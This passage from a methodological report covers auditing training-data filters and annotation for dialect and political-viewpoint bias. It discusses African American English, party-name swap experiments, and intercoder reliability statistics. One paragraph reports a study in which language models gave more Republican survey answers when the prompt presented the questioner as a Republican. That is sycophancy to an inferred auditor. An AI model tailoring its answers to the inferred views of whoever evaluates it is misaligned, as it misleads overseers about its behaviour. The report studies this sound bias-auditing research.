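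A second experiment used texts of known origin: transcripts of conversations in the dialect, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics, so filters can treat genres of the same dialect differently. The experiment can't show whether filters penalize the dialect itself, because it included no mainstream English for comparison.

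A strict filter can still have a very large effect. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. Based on the document counts in Deas and colleagues, it contains about 3.7 percent of FineWeb's documents, but only about 0.12 percent of those that the dialect classifier labelled as African American Language. The filter kept dialect-labelled documents about one thirtieth as often as documents overall. Some of this gap must come from removing spam and lyrics, but the counts don't show how much comes from removing ordinary writing in the dialect.

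### Whether native speakers agree about harm

The three annotators agreed well on whether a text had dialect features, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.747. They agreed much less on whether a human-written dialect text reinforced stereotypes (kappa −0.021) or would be appropriate for a language model to produce (kappa 0.188).

These last two scores come from an average of only about 14 texts per pair of annotators. For a single pair, the 95 percent interval around kappa is therefore roughly plus or minus 0.5. The true agreement could be moderate but is unlikely to be high. Some of the disagreement may also come from the study's design, because the researchers wanted personal views and so gave no detailed definitions.

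Deas and colleagues report that 24.5 percent of the dialect texts in C4 reinforce stereotypes. Because the annotators agreed about as often as chance would predict, that figure depends heavily on how an auditor combines their labels, as in the Chinese check. If three people each flag 24.5 percent of texts independently, 57 percent of the texts get at least one flag and 1.5 percent get all three.

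It is still better to include members of the affected group as annotators than to leave them out, because they can recognise the dialect and notice when someone is faking it. But their labels don't add up to a single group opinion about harm. An auditor who reports one percentage for harm to a group should also report how far each annotator's percentage was from it.

### Other varieties and other languages

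The largest study covering English outside the United States, by Lucy and colleagues, ran ten language and quality filters on pages from 10.3 million websites and inferred each site's country from its "about" page. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from eastern Asia as pages from northern Europe, and every language filter scored Asian sites lowest even after allowing for topic and length. The filters misread English on some pages because of local names of people, places or products, while other pages did mix languages. A filter that classifies each page as a whole can discard all the English on a page with a Chinese translation underneath.

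*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters that block unsafe requests to image generators, using standard English prompts and translations of them into several dialects, including Indian English. It also tested prompts with typing errors that changed the text by a similar amount, to check whether the filters were just reacting to unfamiliar text. The typing errors hardly affected the results, while dialect grammar had substantial effects overall. For Indian English, though, dialect grammar had almost the same effect as typing errors. Translating prompts is a better test than comparing web documents because it keeps the meaning nearly the same. The Indian English result also shows that findings for one dialect may not hold for another.

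For Singapore, *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) uses parallel hateful sentences in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, which keeps the content similar across languages. In interviews for *Think Outside the Data* (2025), researchers working on languages with little training data said that large language models often misclassify text that mixes languages.

There is less evidence about Nigerian English, and ordinary random samples would contain little of it. Dodge and colleagues located the servers behind 175,000 random web addresses from C4 and found 0.03 percent as many in Nigeria as in the United States, or about 27 addresses. Many Nigerian sites use servers abroad, so the true number of Nigerian pages is probably higher, but an auditor can't find those pages by server location.

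Language filters can also greatly overestimate how much text exists in a small language. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that its language filter assigned two terabytes of text to Dagbani, which has around a million speakers and little presence online. Much of that text was not Dagbani, and the paper suggests that one cause is English text in the Wikipedia pages used to train such filters. This is another example of the base-rate effect, because English pages vastly outnumber Dagbani ones.

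### The case for filtering and the replies

Developers filter training data because this usually improves models' scores on standard tests. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), accuracy was 6 percent higher for models trained on the highest-scoring text than for those trained on the lowest-scoring text. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) found that, across 35 languages, filters based on language models clearly outperform simple rules. For German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that repeating a small, high-quality selection several times worked better than training once on a larger, less filtered collection, so strict filtering may be practical even when it leaves little text in a language other than English.

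One reply is that these tests can't detect the loss of dialect. Deas and colleagues point out that developers choose filters by their results on benchmarks such as academic exams, which are unlikely to contain African American Language. A filter could remove all African American Language from the training data without lowering the score. According to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), removing text by or about minorities can limit a model's ability to understand their dialects. None of these studies trained two models that differed only in how much dialect their filters removed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

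Others question how much strict filtering is needed. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that quality classifiers help by removing the worst text, and that the text they keep doesn't particularly resemble the reference examples. If so, a developer might get much of the benefit from a lower cut-off, which would keep documents with middling scores. But the best cut-off depends on how much computing power is available. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), supposedly low-quality data did surprisingly little harm to pretraining, but the comparison of filters used a pool of only about 670 million tokens, thousands of times smaller than Dolma.

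Keeping more dialect text in training data doesn't necessarily help the dialect's speakers. If the extra text is mostly lyrics and companies' imitations of the dialect, a model may learn a caricature. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English, so a model may need to understand a dialect without writing in it.

### Measuring error rates by dialect

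Each variety needs its own validation set, and a random sample won't provide one. Of 10,000 random documents from C4, the classifier would label about eight as African American Language, and perhaps three of those would contain features that a native speaker recognised. Selecting documents with high classifier scores doesn't solve this, because those documents are the most likely to be lists of names.

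Texts of known origin, such as recorded conversations, are more reliable. A hundred harmless texts in each variety would be enough to detect a gap in false-positive rates like the one Sap and colleagues found (46 versus 9 percent). But transcripts of speech differ from web pages, so the auditor would also need dialect writing from blogs or forums where writers identify themselves. The texts in the two varieties should match in topic and length. Typing errors can serve as a control for unfamiliar spelling.

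Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers who release word lists for filtering also document how often each list flags content about different groups. The same practice would work for dialects and for classifiers. This documentation would be more useful if developers also kept a random sample of what each filter removed, since an auditor with only the finished corpus can't tell whether a dialect is missing because few people wrote in it online or because a filter deleted it.

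## Classifier mistakes that follow political viewpoint

Political viewpoint can affect labels in much the same way as dialect. A conservative and a liberal may label the same post differently, and a classifier may label a sentence differently if the party it mentions is swapped for another. In an audit that compares left-wing with right-wing text, such errors can make the two sides look more different or more alike than they are.

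### Annotators' politics and their toxicity ratings

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found social media posts. In one study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words but no insults to any group. More conservative raters found the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and less racist (−0.44), and they found the swearing more offensive (0.17). Politics accounts for 14 to 19 percent of the variation between raters on the anti-Black posts and about 3 percent on the swearing (the squares of these correlations).

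Conservative raters were not consistently stricter or more lenient than liberal ones, so an auditor couldn't correct for their politics with a single adjustment. Scores on a questionnaire about racist beliefs predicted ratings of the anti-Black posts better than politics did, with correlations of −0.51 and −0.57.

In the other study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Conservatives gave the dialect posts higher ratings for offensiveness and racism, but political leaning did not significantly predict ratings of the anti-Black posts. This study had fewer raters and could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the largest political effect in the research comes from only five hand-picked posts.

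### The same statement under different party names

Ratings like these can't show which rater is right, but changing only the party name on a statement can at least show whether the label depends on something other than the statement. In 2018 the political scientists Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer tried this with 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed anything that identified the party, then randomly added one of four party names or none. Ten people coded each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. The coders were more likely to choose "positive" when they saw the Greens' name and "negative" when they saw the far-right Freedom Party's. The names of the two centrist parties made no difference.

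Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the experiment with four language models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Each model labelled every statement under all five conditions, ten times over, and the researchers took the most common label. Their regression implies these shares for the same 200 statements:

| Party name shown | Positive | Negative |
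|---|---|---|
| Greens | 56% | 22% |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 49% | 27% |
| None | 42% | 33% |
| People's Party (centre-right) | 40% | 35% |
| Freedom Party | 26% | 50% |

The Greens' name affected the models' labels more than the human coders' labels. For a statement of average content, it raised the chance of a positive label by 46 percentage points for the models and 22 points for the human coders. Part of this gap comes from different starting points, since the human coders would have labeled such a statement positive about half the time without the name. But the regression coefficient, which accounts for the different starting points, is also about twice as large for the models.

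Comparing a model's labels with those of human coders can reveal mistakes that follow political viewpoint. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders had an alpha of 0.68 on statements with the Social Democrats' name, but only 0.37 on statements with the Freedom Party's. Running the same model again would not reveal the problem, since the two Llama models gave almost identical labels in all ten runs.

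Whether this is an error depends on what the audit measures. A promise of an "objective" immigration policy probably means something different from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. In a more extreme case discussed in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85 percent to zero when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government. The source is useful evidence if an audit measures what authors probably mean, but changing the name should not change the label if the audit measures the documents' stated content.

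More recently, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested many more names in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They put the names of 984 politicians into sentences whose correct label did not depend on the name, and tested 16 open models on tasks such as detecting misconduct. Left-wing and centrist politicians received an average score of +0.04, and right-wing and far-right politicians −0.05. The researchers call this gap substantial because it is nearly as large as the standard deviation of politicians' average scores. For a single sentence, however, the gap is only about 0.09 standard deviations, so changing the name may rarely change the label. Even a small error in one direction still matters in a large corpus, because it doesn't average out.

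*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) also reports negative bias towards right-wing conservative parties in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, but the models in that study voted on motions rather than labelling text. Neither study tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Elbouanani and colleagues found somewhat larger name effects in larger models and smaller ones in models trained to follow instructions, so the size of the effect in the newest systems is hard to predict.

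### Giving the classifier an ideology

Instructions can also change a model's political errors. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had models answer a political questionnaire as 200,000 fictional people. For each model, they picked 400 personas with extreme answers and had the model look for hate speech in each role. Accuracy on general hate speech barely changed. For Qwen2.5-32B, it was 80.8 percent without a persona and 81.3 percent with one.

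The results were different for 688 Reddit posts that were all hateful towards a political group. The figures below are therefore sensitivities, and they are for the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

| Target of the post | Flagged by left-wing personas | Flagged by right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 70% | 51% |
| Left-wingers | 61% | 41% |
| Conservatives | 54% | 62% |
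| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% |

Both sets of personas judged the same posts, so the differences within each row come from the personas. Differences between rows may also reflect how obvious the hatred in the posts was. In the smallest text model, left-wing personas flagged more posts whichever side the posts targeted.

The researchers deliberately chose extreme personas, so ordinary instructions would probably have a smaller effect. None of the 688 posts was harmless, so the study can't show whether the more sensitive personas raised more false alarms. But accuracy on general hate speech stayed stable, so an auditor's ordinary accuracy check can miss that a classifier treats attacks on the two sides differently.

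Auditors should also leave information about themselves out of the prompt. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), models gave noticeably more Republican answers to survey questions when the prompt presented the questioner as a Republican, while presenting the questioner as a Democrat made little difference. Labelling documents is a different task, so the effect may not carry over, but leaving this information out has no downside.

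### Topic, tone and the neutral label

A classifier may judge a document's politics by its topic instead of its argument. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) describes a news analysis tool whose language model associated climate change with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, whatever the article argued. Such a model could label an article in favour of admitting more refugees as right-leaning.

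Tone can mislead a classifier in a similar way. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, compared expert and model labels on 9,830 news articles. Both experts and models tended to give more right-wing labels to articles that covered Republican topics more favourably, but the effects were two to three times as large for models not trained on the experts' labels. Training GPT-4o-mini on such labels reduced its effects to nearly the experts' level. Llama 3.3, one of the models tested, also produced the sentiment scores, which may have exaggerated its result.

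Many audits also include a neutral label, which can cover recipes with no political content, election reports that take no side, essays that present both sides, and manifestos for centrist policies. The Austrian experiment also used "neutral" for unclear statements. If a classifier assigns this label whenever its confidence is low, a corpus full of strong opinions can look balanced.

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found that three small open models underestimated opposition to abortion in 280 tweets. Humans labelled 67.5 percent of the tweets as against abortion, but the models labelled only 28 to 44 percent that way and marked many of the tweets they missed as "none". Kotte tried four prompts, and the best result from any model was still 14 points too low.

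Some evidence also suggests that political bias is not the main source of error. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) tested three models on four datasets. The best predictor of whether a model agreed with an annotator was how much the annotators disagreed with one another, not the annotator's demographic group. The paper concludes that models can label such data without substantially harming how groups are represented. This is reassuring about typical labels, but an agreement rate does not show whether a model's errors favour one side.

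### Tests an auditor can run

The easiest test is to run the classifier on the same documents with the original party names, with a rival party's names and with placeholders. *Polistemics* (2026), which evaluates models as sources of political information, uses placeholders such as "Party A". These are safer than invented personal names, because even fictional names affected the results in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025). Most of the names that drew negative labels were non-Western, and "Vladimir" was especially common among them.

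The test needs few documents because it compares each one with itself. Suppose the classifier's label changes from left-leaning to right-leaning for 90 of 1,000 documents when the auditor swaps the names, and changes the other way for 10. The net shift is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1 point. Comparing two separate samples of 1,000 documents each would give a standard error of about 2 points.

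Removing names doesn't hide the author's viewpoint, though. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, had a model play readers with different values and react to 1,075 posts by three Spanish party leaders on a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support). Adding the name of Santiago Abascal, who leads the radical right party VOX, lowered support for the same post by 0.19. Without names, Abascal's posts averaged −0.35, while those of the centre-left prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, averaged +0.47. The content made a much larger difference than the name, and a name-swap test can't detect bias about content.

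Swapping names can also produce implausible text, such as an attack on the government under the prime minister's name. Yeste and colleagues identified at least 46 percent of their posts as implausible under one or more of the names, and the largest drops in support came from these mismatched pairings of post and name. So an auditor should report results for plausible and implausible swaps separately.

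Auditors can test how viewpoint alone affects a classifier by using pairs of documents that argue opposite sides. The two documents should match in topic, length, style and strength of opinion. For example, one might argue that a city should house more refugees because it has room, and the other that it should house fewer because it has none. The auditor checks whether the classifier recognises both sides equally often. For hate speech, replacing "liberals" with "conservatives" in the same insult gives an almost exact match.

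Small differences in style can distort the comparison. For example, arguments against a policy may use "not" more often, and a classifier may react to that word. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) checked for this by training a simple model on short word sequences. The simple model showed the same political bias as the language model on one of four datasets, so style may be the cause there.

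Artificial pairs may not resemble the corpus, so an auditor also needs separate error rates for left-wing and right-wing documents from real sources. A single total can hide large errors. One of Kotte's models estimated that 43.0 percent of a set of tweets were hateful, the same share as in the human labels. But it missed 32 percent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24 percent of the others, and the two kinds of error cancelled out in the total.

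An auditor needs about 300 documents from each political side to detect a difference between a classifier's sensitivity of 80 percent on one side and 70 percent on the other. If 1.6 percent of the documents in a corpus lean right, a random sample would need almost 19,000 documents to include 300 right-leaning ones. Party manifestos and opinion columns are quicker to collect, but error rates measured on them may not apply to ordinary web pages.

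### Equal error rates or equal precision

People who call a classifier politically neutral may mean that it has the same error rates for both sides, or that its flags are equally likely to be correct for both sides (equal precision). When one side is more common than the other, an imperfect classifier generally can't meet both standards.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relationship while studying scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. In the terms used here, it is:

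false-positive rate = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − precision) / precision × sensitivity

If a classifier has the same precision and sensitivity for both sides but prevalence differs, its false-positive rates must also differ, unless it produces no false positives.

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents, of which 4,000 lean left and 1,000 lean right. The auditor runs one yes-or-no classifier for each leaning. The table shows two possible versions of the right-leaning classifier.

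| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning, equal error rates | Right-leaning, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 3,200 | 800 | 800 |
| False flags | 960 | 990 | 240 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% | 0.24% |
| Precision | 77% | 45% | 77% |

With equal error rates, more than half of the documents flagged as right-leaning are false positives, compared with less than a quarter of those flagged as left-leaning. To achieve equal precision, the classifier for right-leaning documents needs a false-positive rate about a quarter of that of the classifier for left-leaning documents.

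Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for classifiers that give probabilities. Suppose a classifier scores left-wing and right-wing documents for hate speech. On each side, 30 percent of the documents that score 30 percent should be hateful. Hateful documents should get the same average score on both sides, and so should harmless ones. The classifier can meet all three conditions only if hate speech is equally common on both sides or the classifier predicts perfectly. Even meeting them approximately requires that one of those two cases be approximately true.

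The right error measure depends on how the labels will be used. An auditor estimating prevalence can correct for different error rates if the rates for each political side are known. If a developer plans to delete every flagged document, precision matters more, because it determines what share of the deletions on each side are mistakes.

### Balanced panels or named issues

One proposed remedy is to have both liberals and conservatives label every document. Sap and colleagues collected ratings from two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters for each post in their larger set. With a panel like this, no political group sets the standard alone, and the auditor can see which documents the groups disagree about.

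The strongest objection to a balanced panel is that it may not be accurate. Suppose 100 posts are racist by the audit's definition, and liberal labellers recognise 90 of them and conservative labellers 60. A balanced panel would recognise 75 on average, which is worse than the liberals alone. Balance improves accuracy only when the two groups err in opposite directions, and the auditor can't tell whether they do without an independent standard. Sap and colleagues also consider a majority vote an inadequate summary of such ratings. Publishing a separate percentage for each group avoids that problem but leaves the audit with no overall result.

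The other remedy is to drop the left-right label and record positions on specific issues, such as whether a document supports a higher minimum wage. A single left-right label would hide the fact that someone favours both high taxes and strict immigration limits. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026), which adapts models to the judgements of individual annotators, uses tweets labelled on twelve aspects of politics. Issue labels also work better across countries, because the political centre differs between them.

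But some of the largest errors described above occurred on named issues. The Austrian statements were all about immigration, and the tweets in which Kotte's models missed so much opposition were all about abortion. A narrower question makes the definition clearer, but it doesn't make the classifier less sensitive to party names or less likely to choose "neutral". Each position is also rarer than a general left or right leaning, so the base-rate effect lowers precision. Somebody also still has to decide which issues to include.

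## How far trained coders agree on ideology

Political scientists have labelled positions on named issues for decades. Since 1979 the Manifesto Project has collected parties' election programmes and sorted their sentences into policy categories. It has covered nearly 4,000 programmes from more than 50 countries, as Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016) report in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*. Its coders are country specialists who read openly political text in the original language. Auditors labelling ordinary web pages will rarely have such good conditions, so the project's record gives a rough idea of the best they can expect from human labels.

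### From sentences to a left-right score

A coder first divides a programme into quasi-sentences, each making one statement. "We will cut income tax and hire more police" contains two. The coder then assigns each quasi-sentence to one of 56 categories, or leaves it uncoded if none fits. Some categories come in pairs, such as expanding and limiting the welfare state.

The project's best-known product is a left-right score:

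left-right score = percentage of quasi-sentences in 13 right-wing categories − percentage in 13 left-wing categories

The right-wing categories include free enterprise, law and order, traditional morality and support for the military. The left-wing ones include market regulation, nationalisation, welfare expansion and peace. The other 30, such as environmental protection, count only towards the total. A programme with 1,000 quasi-sentences, of which 300 are right-wing and 200 left-wing, scores +10. The score runs from −100 to +100. A zero can mean that the two sides balance or that the programme hardly mentions any of the 26 topics.

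### One coder per programme

In the project's first decade, the researchers coded the programmes themselves and relied on long group discussions to stay consistent. From 1989 a Berlin research centre paid for coders, who trained with a handbook and a reliability test, according to *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens, 2002). But nearly every programme had only one coder, so the published data couldn't show how often a second coder would have chosen differently.

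For *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos* (2012), Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit had trained volunteers code sample texts supplied by the Manifesto Project, then compared the results with one another and with the project's own "gold standard" codes. From the second comparison they built a misclassification matrix, which estimates how often a sentence that belongs in one category is put in each of the others. They also showed how these errors affect the left-right score. They concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem" and that the project should greatly simplify its scheme. In later work with colleagues, they blamed the number of categories and the unclear boundaries between them. Volunteers may have been less careful than paid coders, but because the project used one coder per text, it had no routine way to show that its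 own staff did better.

McDonald and Budge, who worked on the project, defend its scores in *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*. They accept that all such estimates contain error, but point out that the scores have held up in many kinds of research. They argue that one earlier assessment of random error greatly overstated the data's reliability and another understated it. Their method extends classical test theory, which treats each observed score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true differences.

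Unreliable sentence labels can still produce fairly reliable party scores. If true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and random errors have a standard deviation of 8, reliability is 400 / (400 + 64), or 0.86. Unreliable labels are therefore acceptable for comparing whole programmes, but they are more of a problem in a corpus audit that tallies individual documents, because each document's label counts separately.

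The project did not simplify the scheme as its critics wanted. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which tests language models as annotators, reports that the project's 2024 dataset still had 56 categories. It describes the project's coders as trained country experts, mostly political scientists or students of political science.

### Six experts and a simpler scheme

Benoit and colleagues tried a much simpler scheme on 18 British party manifestos from 1987 to 2010. Readers decided whether each sentence was about economic policy, social policy or neither. They then rated economic sentences from left to right and social ones from liberal to conservative, both on five-point scales.

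The same six experts, three of whom co-wrote the article, read all 5,444 sentences from 1987 and 1997. All six chose the same policy area for only 35 percent of the sentences. On average, two experts agreed on 68 percent, and chance alone would produce 41 percent. The published counts therefore give a Fleiss's kappa of about 0.46, but Benoit and colleagues report 0.93 for this task.

In 94 percent of the disagreements between two experts, one saw economic or social policy in a sentence and the other saw neither. They rarely confused the two policy areas. Auditors may therefore have more trouble separating political text from neutral text than choosing between two political labels.

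### Why kappa falls when content is rare

Kappa depends on how common a property is as well as on how good the coders are. For two coders with the same error rates, who make their mistakes independently:

kappa = prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (sensitivity − false-positive rate)² / (flagged share × (1 − flagged share))

The table applies this to two coders who each have 80 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false-positive rate.

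| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa | Precision of each coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 0.65 | 99% |
| 20% | 92% | 0.71 | 95% |
| 5% | 97% | 0.63 | 81% |
| 2% | 97% | 0.49 | 62% |
| 1% | 98% | 0.35 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 0.06 | 7% |

The coders' skill is the same in every row. At 2 percent prevalence, 200 of 10,000 texts have the property. Each coder flags 160 of these and 98 that don't have it, but both coders flag only about 129 of the same texts. Most of their false flags fall on different texts, which lowers kappa. If they never flagged a text without the property, kappa would be about 0.80.

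A low kappa on extremist content therefore doesn't prove that coders are worse at recognising extremism than, say, tax policy. To compare the two skills, an auditor could have coders label test sets where extremism and tax policy are equally common. The low kappa is still a useful warning about the corpus, because at 2 percent prevalence more than a third of each coder's flags are wrong.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies and independently labelled 100 texts for each question. Pairs of coders agreed on 90 percent of texts when judging whether a text concerned commercial issues, but alpha was only 0.37. They agreed on 72 percent for gun control, where alpha was slightly higher, at 0.41. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, which was high for commercial issues because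 positive labels were rare.

Alpha can still be high when content is rare. For negative campaigning, it was 0.87 with 98.7 percent agreement, which implies that only about 5 percent of labels were positive. Attacks on an opponent are probably easy to recognise, so the coders rarely applied the label by mistake.

Kappa also can't show whether one coder flags more documents than the other. Suppose two coders read 1,000 documents and each flags 100 as right-leaning, with 80 in common. Kappa is 0.78, and both estimate a share of 10 percent. If one coder flags 120 documents and the other flags 80 of those, kappa is again 0.78, but their estimates are 12 and 8 percent. In *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) argue that researchers often improve their coding until agreement reaches some threshold, then settle the remaining disagreements arbitrarily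 and ignore them, which can severely bias the results.

### How random mistakes move extreme texts

Careless mistakes pull extreme texts towards the centre even when they favour neither side. Suppose 50 percent of a programme's quasi-sentences are right-wing, 10 percent left-wing and 40 percent neither, for a score of +40. If the coder loses concentration on a random 30 percent of them and picks one of the three labels by chance, the right-wing share becomes 0.7 × 50 + 10 = 45 percent and the left-wing share 0.7 × 10 + 10 = 17 percent, which lowers the score to +28.

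A programme at −40 would likewise move to −28, while one at zero would stay there. The gap between the two extreme parties would shrink from 80 points to 56. Real mistakes are less evenly spread, since coders confuse similar categories more often than unrelated ones, but any tendency to scatter labels across both sides will still move scores somewhat towards zero.

Correlation, the usual test of such scores, can't detect this shrinkage. If every party's score shrinks by 30 percent, the new scores still correlate perfectly with the true ones. That may be acceptable to a researcher who wants to rank parties, but it is a serious problem for an auditor who reports how far a corpus leans or compares its lean with a fixed limit.

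### What averaging removes

Having more people read each text and averaging their scores reduces the coders' individual errors but not any bias they all share. When each coder's score is modelled as the true score plus the shared bias plus an individual error, averaging over k coders divides the variance of the individual errors by k. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and the shared bias is 5 points, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 20.6 points with one coder, 6.4 with 25 and 5.4 with 100, and it never falls below 5.

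It also matters whether coders' judgements are combined before or after the score is calculated. If a hundred coders with the lapses described above each scored the +40 programme, their average score would still be about +28, because that is each coder's expected score. Choosing the most common label for each sentence and then calculating the score would bring it back to almost +40.

A majority vote can greatly improve precision when the content is rare. With 10,000 texts at 2 percent prevalence and the same coders as in the table, a majority of three would flag about 179 texts correctly and three wrongly, if the coders' mistakes are independent. Precision would rise from 62 percent with a single coder to 98 percent.

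Some texts are harder for everyone, so coders' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 language models label the same texts as the human coders. In the seven studies where the humans agreed most, the models matched a third person's label about 89 percent of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66 percent when those two disagreed. A group of paid online workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the coders. Adding readers therefore helps least on the texts that are hardest to label.

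### Crowds compared with experts

Benoit and colleagues tested averaging on a large scale. They paid 1,488 online workers from 49 countries for 215,107 judgements of the British sentences. The workers saw sentences in random order, with two sentences of context on each side and no party name.

Averages over whole programmes were much more consistent than judgements of single sentences. The experts' averages correlated with separate surveys in which political scientists placed the parties, at 0.91 on economic policy and about 0.81 on social policy. The crowd's estimates matched the experts' closely, with concordance coefficients of 0.95 and 0.84. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this coefficient also falls when two sets of scores differ in level or spread, so it could reveal the kind of shrinkage described above. It doesn't fall when the crowd and the experts make the same errors.

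Part of the match comes from quality control. To take part, workers had to give eight of ten test sentences the label on which all the experts had agreed. Workers whose accuracy on further test sentences fell below 80 percent had to leave. These tests keep out people who click at random, but they may also exclude careful readers who understand "left" differently from the experts.

The crowd also rated eight British parties on immigration, a topic the Manifesto Project's original categories did not measure. The job took five hours and cost $360. The results correlated at 0.96 with an expert survey, and a repeat two months later gave 0.94. With only eight parties, the 95 percent interval around 0.96 runs from about 0.79 to 0.99. The parties ranged from the Greens to the far-right British National Party, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

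Comparing labels with behaviour is a better test. Workers scored 36 European Parliament speeches on coal subsidies, translated into six languages. In every language, the average scores perfectly separated the speakers who later voted for the subsidies from those who voted against, so any biases the workers shared did not stop them from telling the two sides apart.

Error in the crowd's scores levelled off at about five judgements per sentence. That figure is a poor guide to how many readers an auditor needs for each web page, because each programme had about 1,000 sentences and its score therefore drew on about 5,000 judgements, while a page labelled once by each of five readers has only five.

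### Asking language models and averaging

Le Mens and Gallego (2025), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, replaced the human readers with models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. They asked a model to place each sentence between 0 and 100 on the same economic and social scales, then averaged the scores over the programme. The best models' averages correlated above 0.90 with the expert coding of the 18 British programmes, about as well as the crowd's did. The method also placed US senators using 100 tweets from each, and these positions agreed closely with how the senators had voted.

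The results for single tweets are more relevant to an audit of short documents. Le Mens and Gallego had about 20 Americans rate each of 899 tweets by members of Congress, without telling them who wrote it or what "left" and "right" meant. Two random people's ratings had a correlation of only 0.55. The average of several people predicted another person's rating better:

| Number of people averaged | Correlation with one other person |
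|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 14 | 0.72 |

These figures closely follow a standard formula in which r is the correlation between two people and N is the number averaged:

correlation with one other person = r × √(N / (1 + (N − 1) × r))

The correlation could not rise above √0.55, or about 0.74, however many people the researchers averaged, because the person being predicted also makes random errors. GPT-4o reached 0.70, so it predicted that person's rating about as well as the average of seven people did. An auditor can fairly take this as evidence that a model's rating is more consistent with general opinion than one person's is, but not as evidence that general opinion is right.

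Most of the agreement came from telling Democrats' tweets apart from Republicans'. The correlation between two people's ratings was about 0.20 for tweets by Democrats alone and about 0.22 for tweets by Republicans alone. GPT-4o's correlation with the average human rating was 0.92 for both parties' tweets together, but 0.68 and 0.66 within each party. A corpus of forum posts and essays probably contains less text that is so clearly Democratic or Republican.

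The high correlations also leave out many tweets. The models could answer "NA" for tweets without political content, and GPT-4o scored only 557 of the 899. GPT-4 Turbo reached a correlation of 0.94 but scored only 469. People also chose "not applicable" more often for the tweets that the models skipped, so skipping them was often reasonable. But a corpus audit has to decide whether such documents are political, the question on which Benoit and colleagues' experts disagreed most. Le Mens and Gallego advise against using the method on new material without checking it first.

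### Accuracy against imperfect labels

An auditor who reports a classifier's accuracy is usually reporting how well it matches human labels. Suppose a single coder from the earlier table labels 10,000 texts, of which 200 (2 percent) have the property. The coder flags 160 of those 200, along with 98 texts that lack the property. Tested against these labels, a classifier that reproduced them exactly, including the mistakes, would score 100 percent on both precision and sensitivity. A classifier that made no mistakes would flag only the 200 texts that have the property, so its measured precision would be 80 percent (160 of 200) and its measured sensitivity 62 percent (160 of 258).

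Test designers sometimes avoid disagreement by keeping only texts on which people agree. One task in *Large Language Model Hacking* uses the crowd's labels from Benoit and colleagues to test whether models can recognise liberal and conservative sentences. It includes a sentence only if more than 80 percent of workers agreed that it was about social policy and more than 80 percent agreed on its direction. With six experts, the first condition would require at least five to agree. At least five agreed on 379 (29 percent) of the 1,319 sentences that at least one expert labelled as social policy. The labels in such a test are trustworthy, but a model's accuracy on these clear cases will tend to overstate its accuracy on a corpus that includes the other 71 percent.

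Nakamura and colleagues prefer to compare a model's agreement with human coders to the coders' agreement with one another. In the seven studies where the coders agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the coders' average was 0.28, and the same models had between 0.29 and 0.44. The researchers conclude that when a recent model disagrees with a person, the model is not necessarily wrong.

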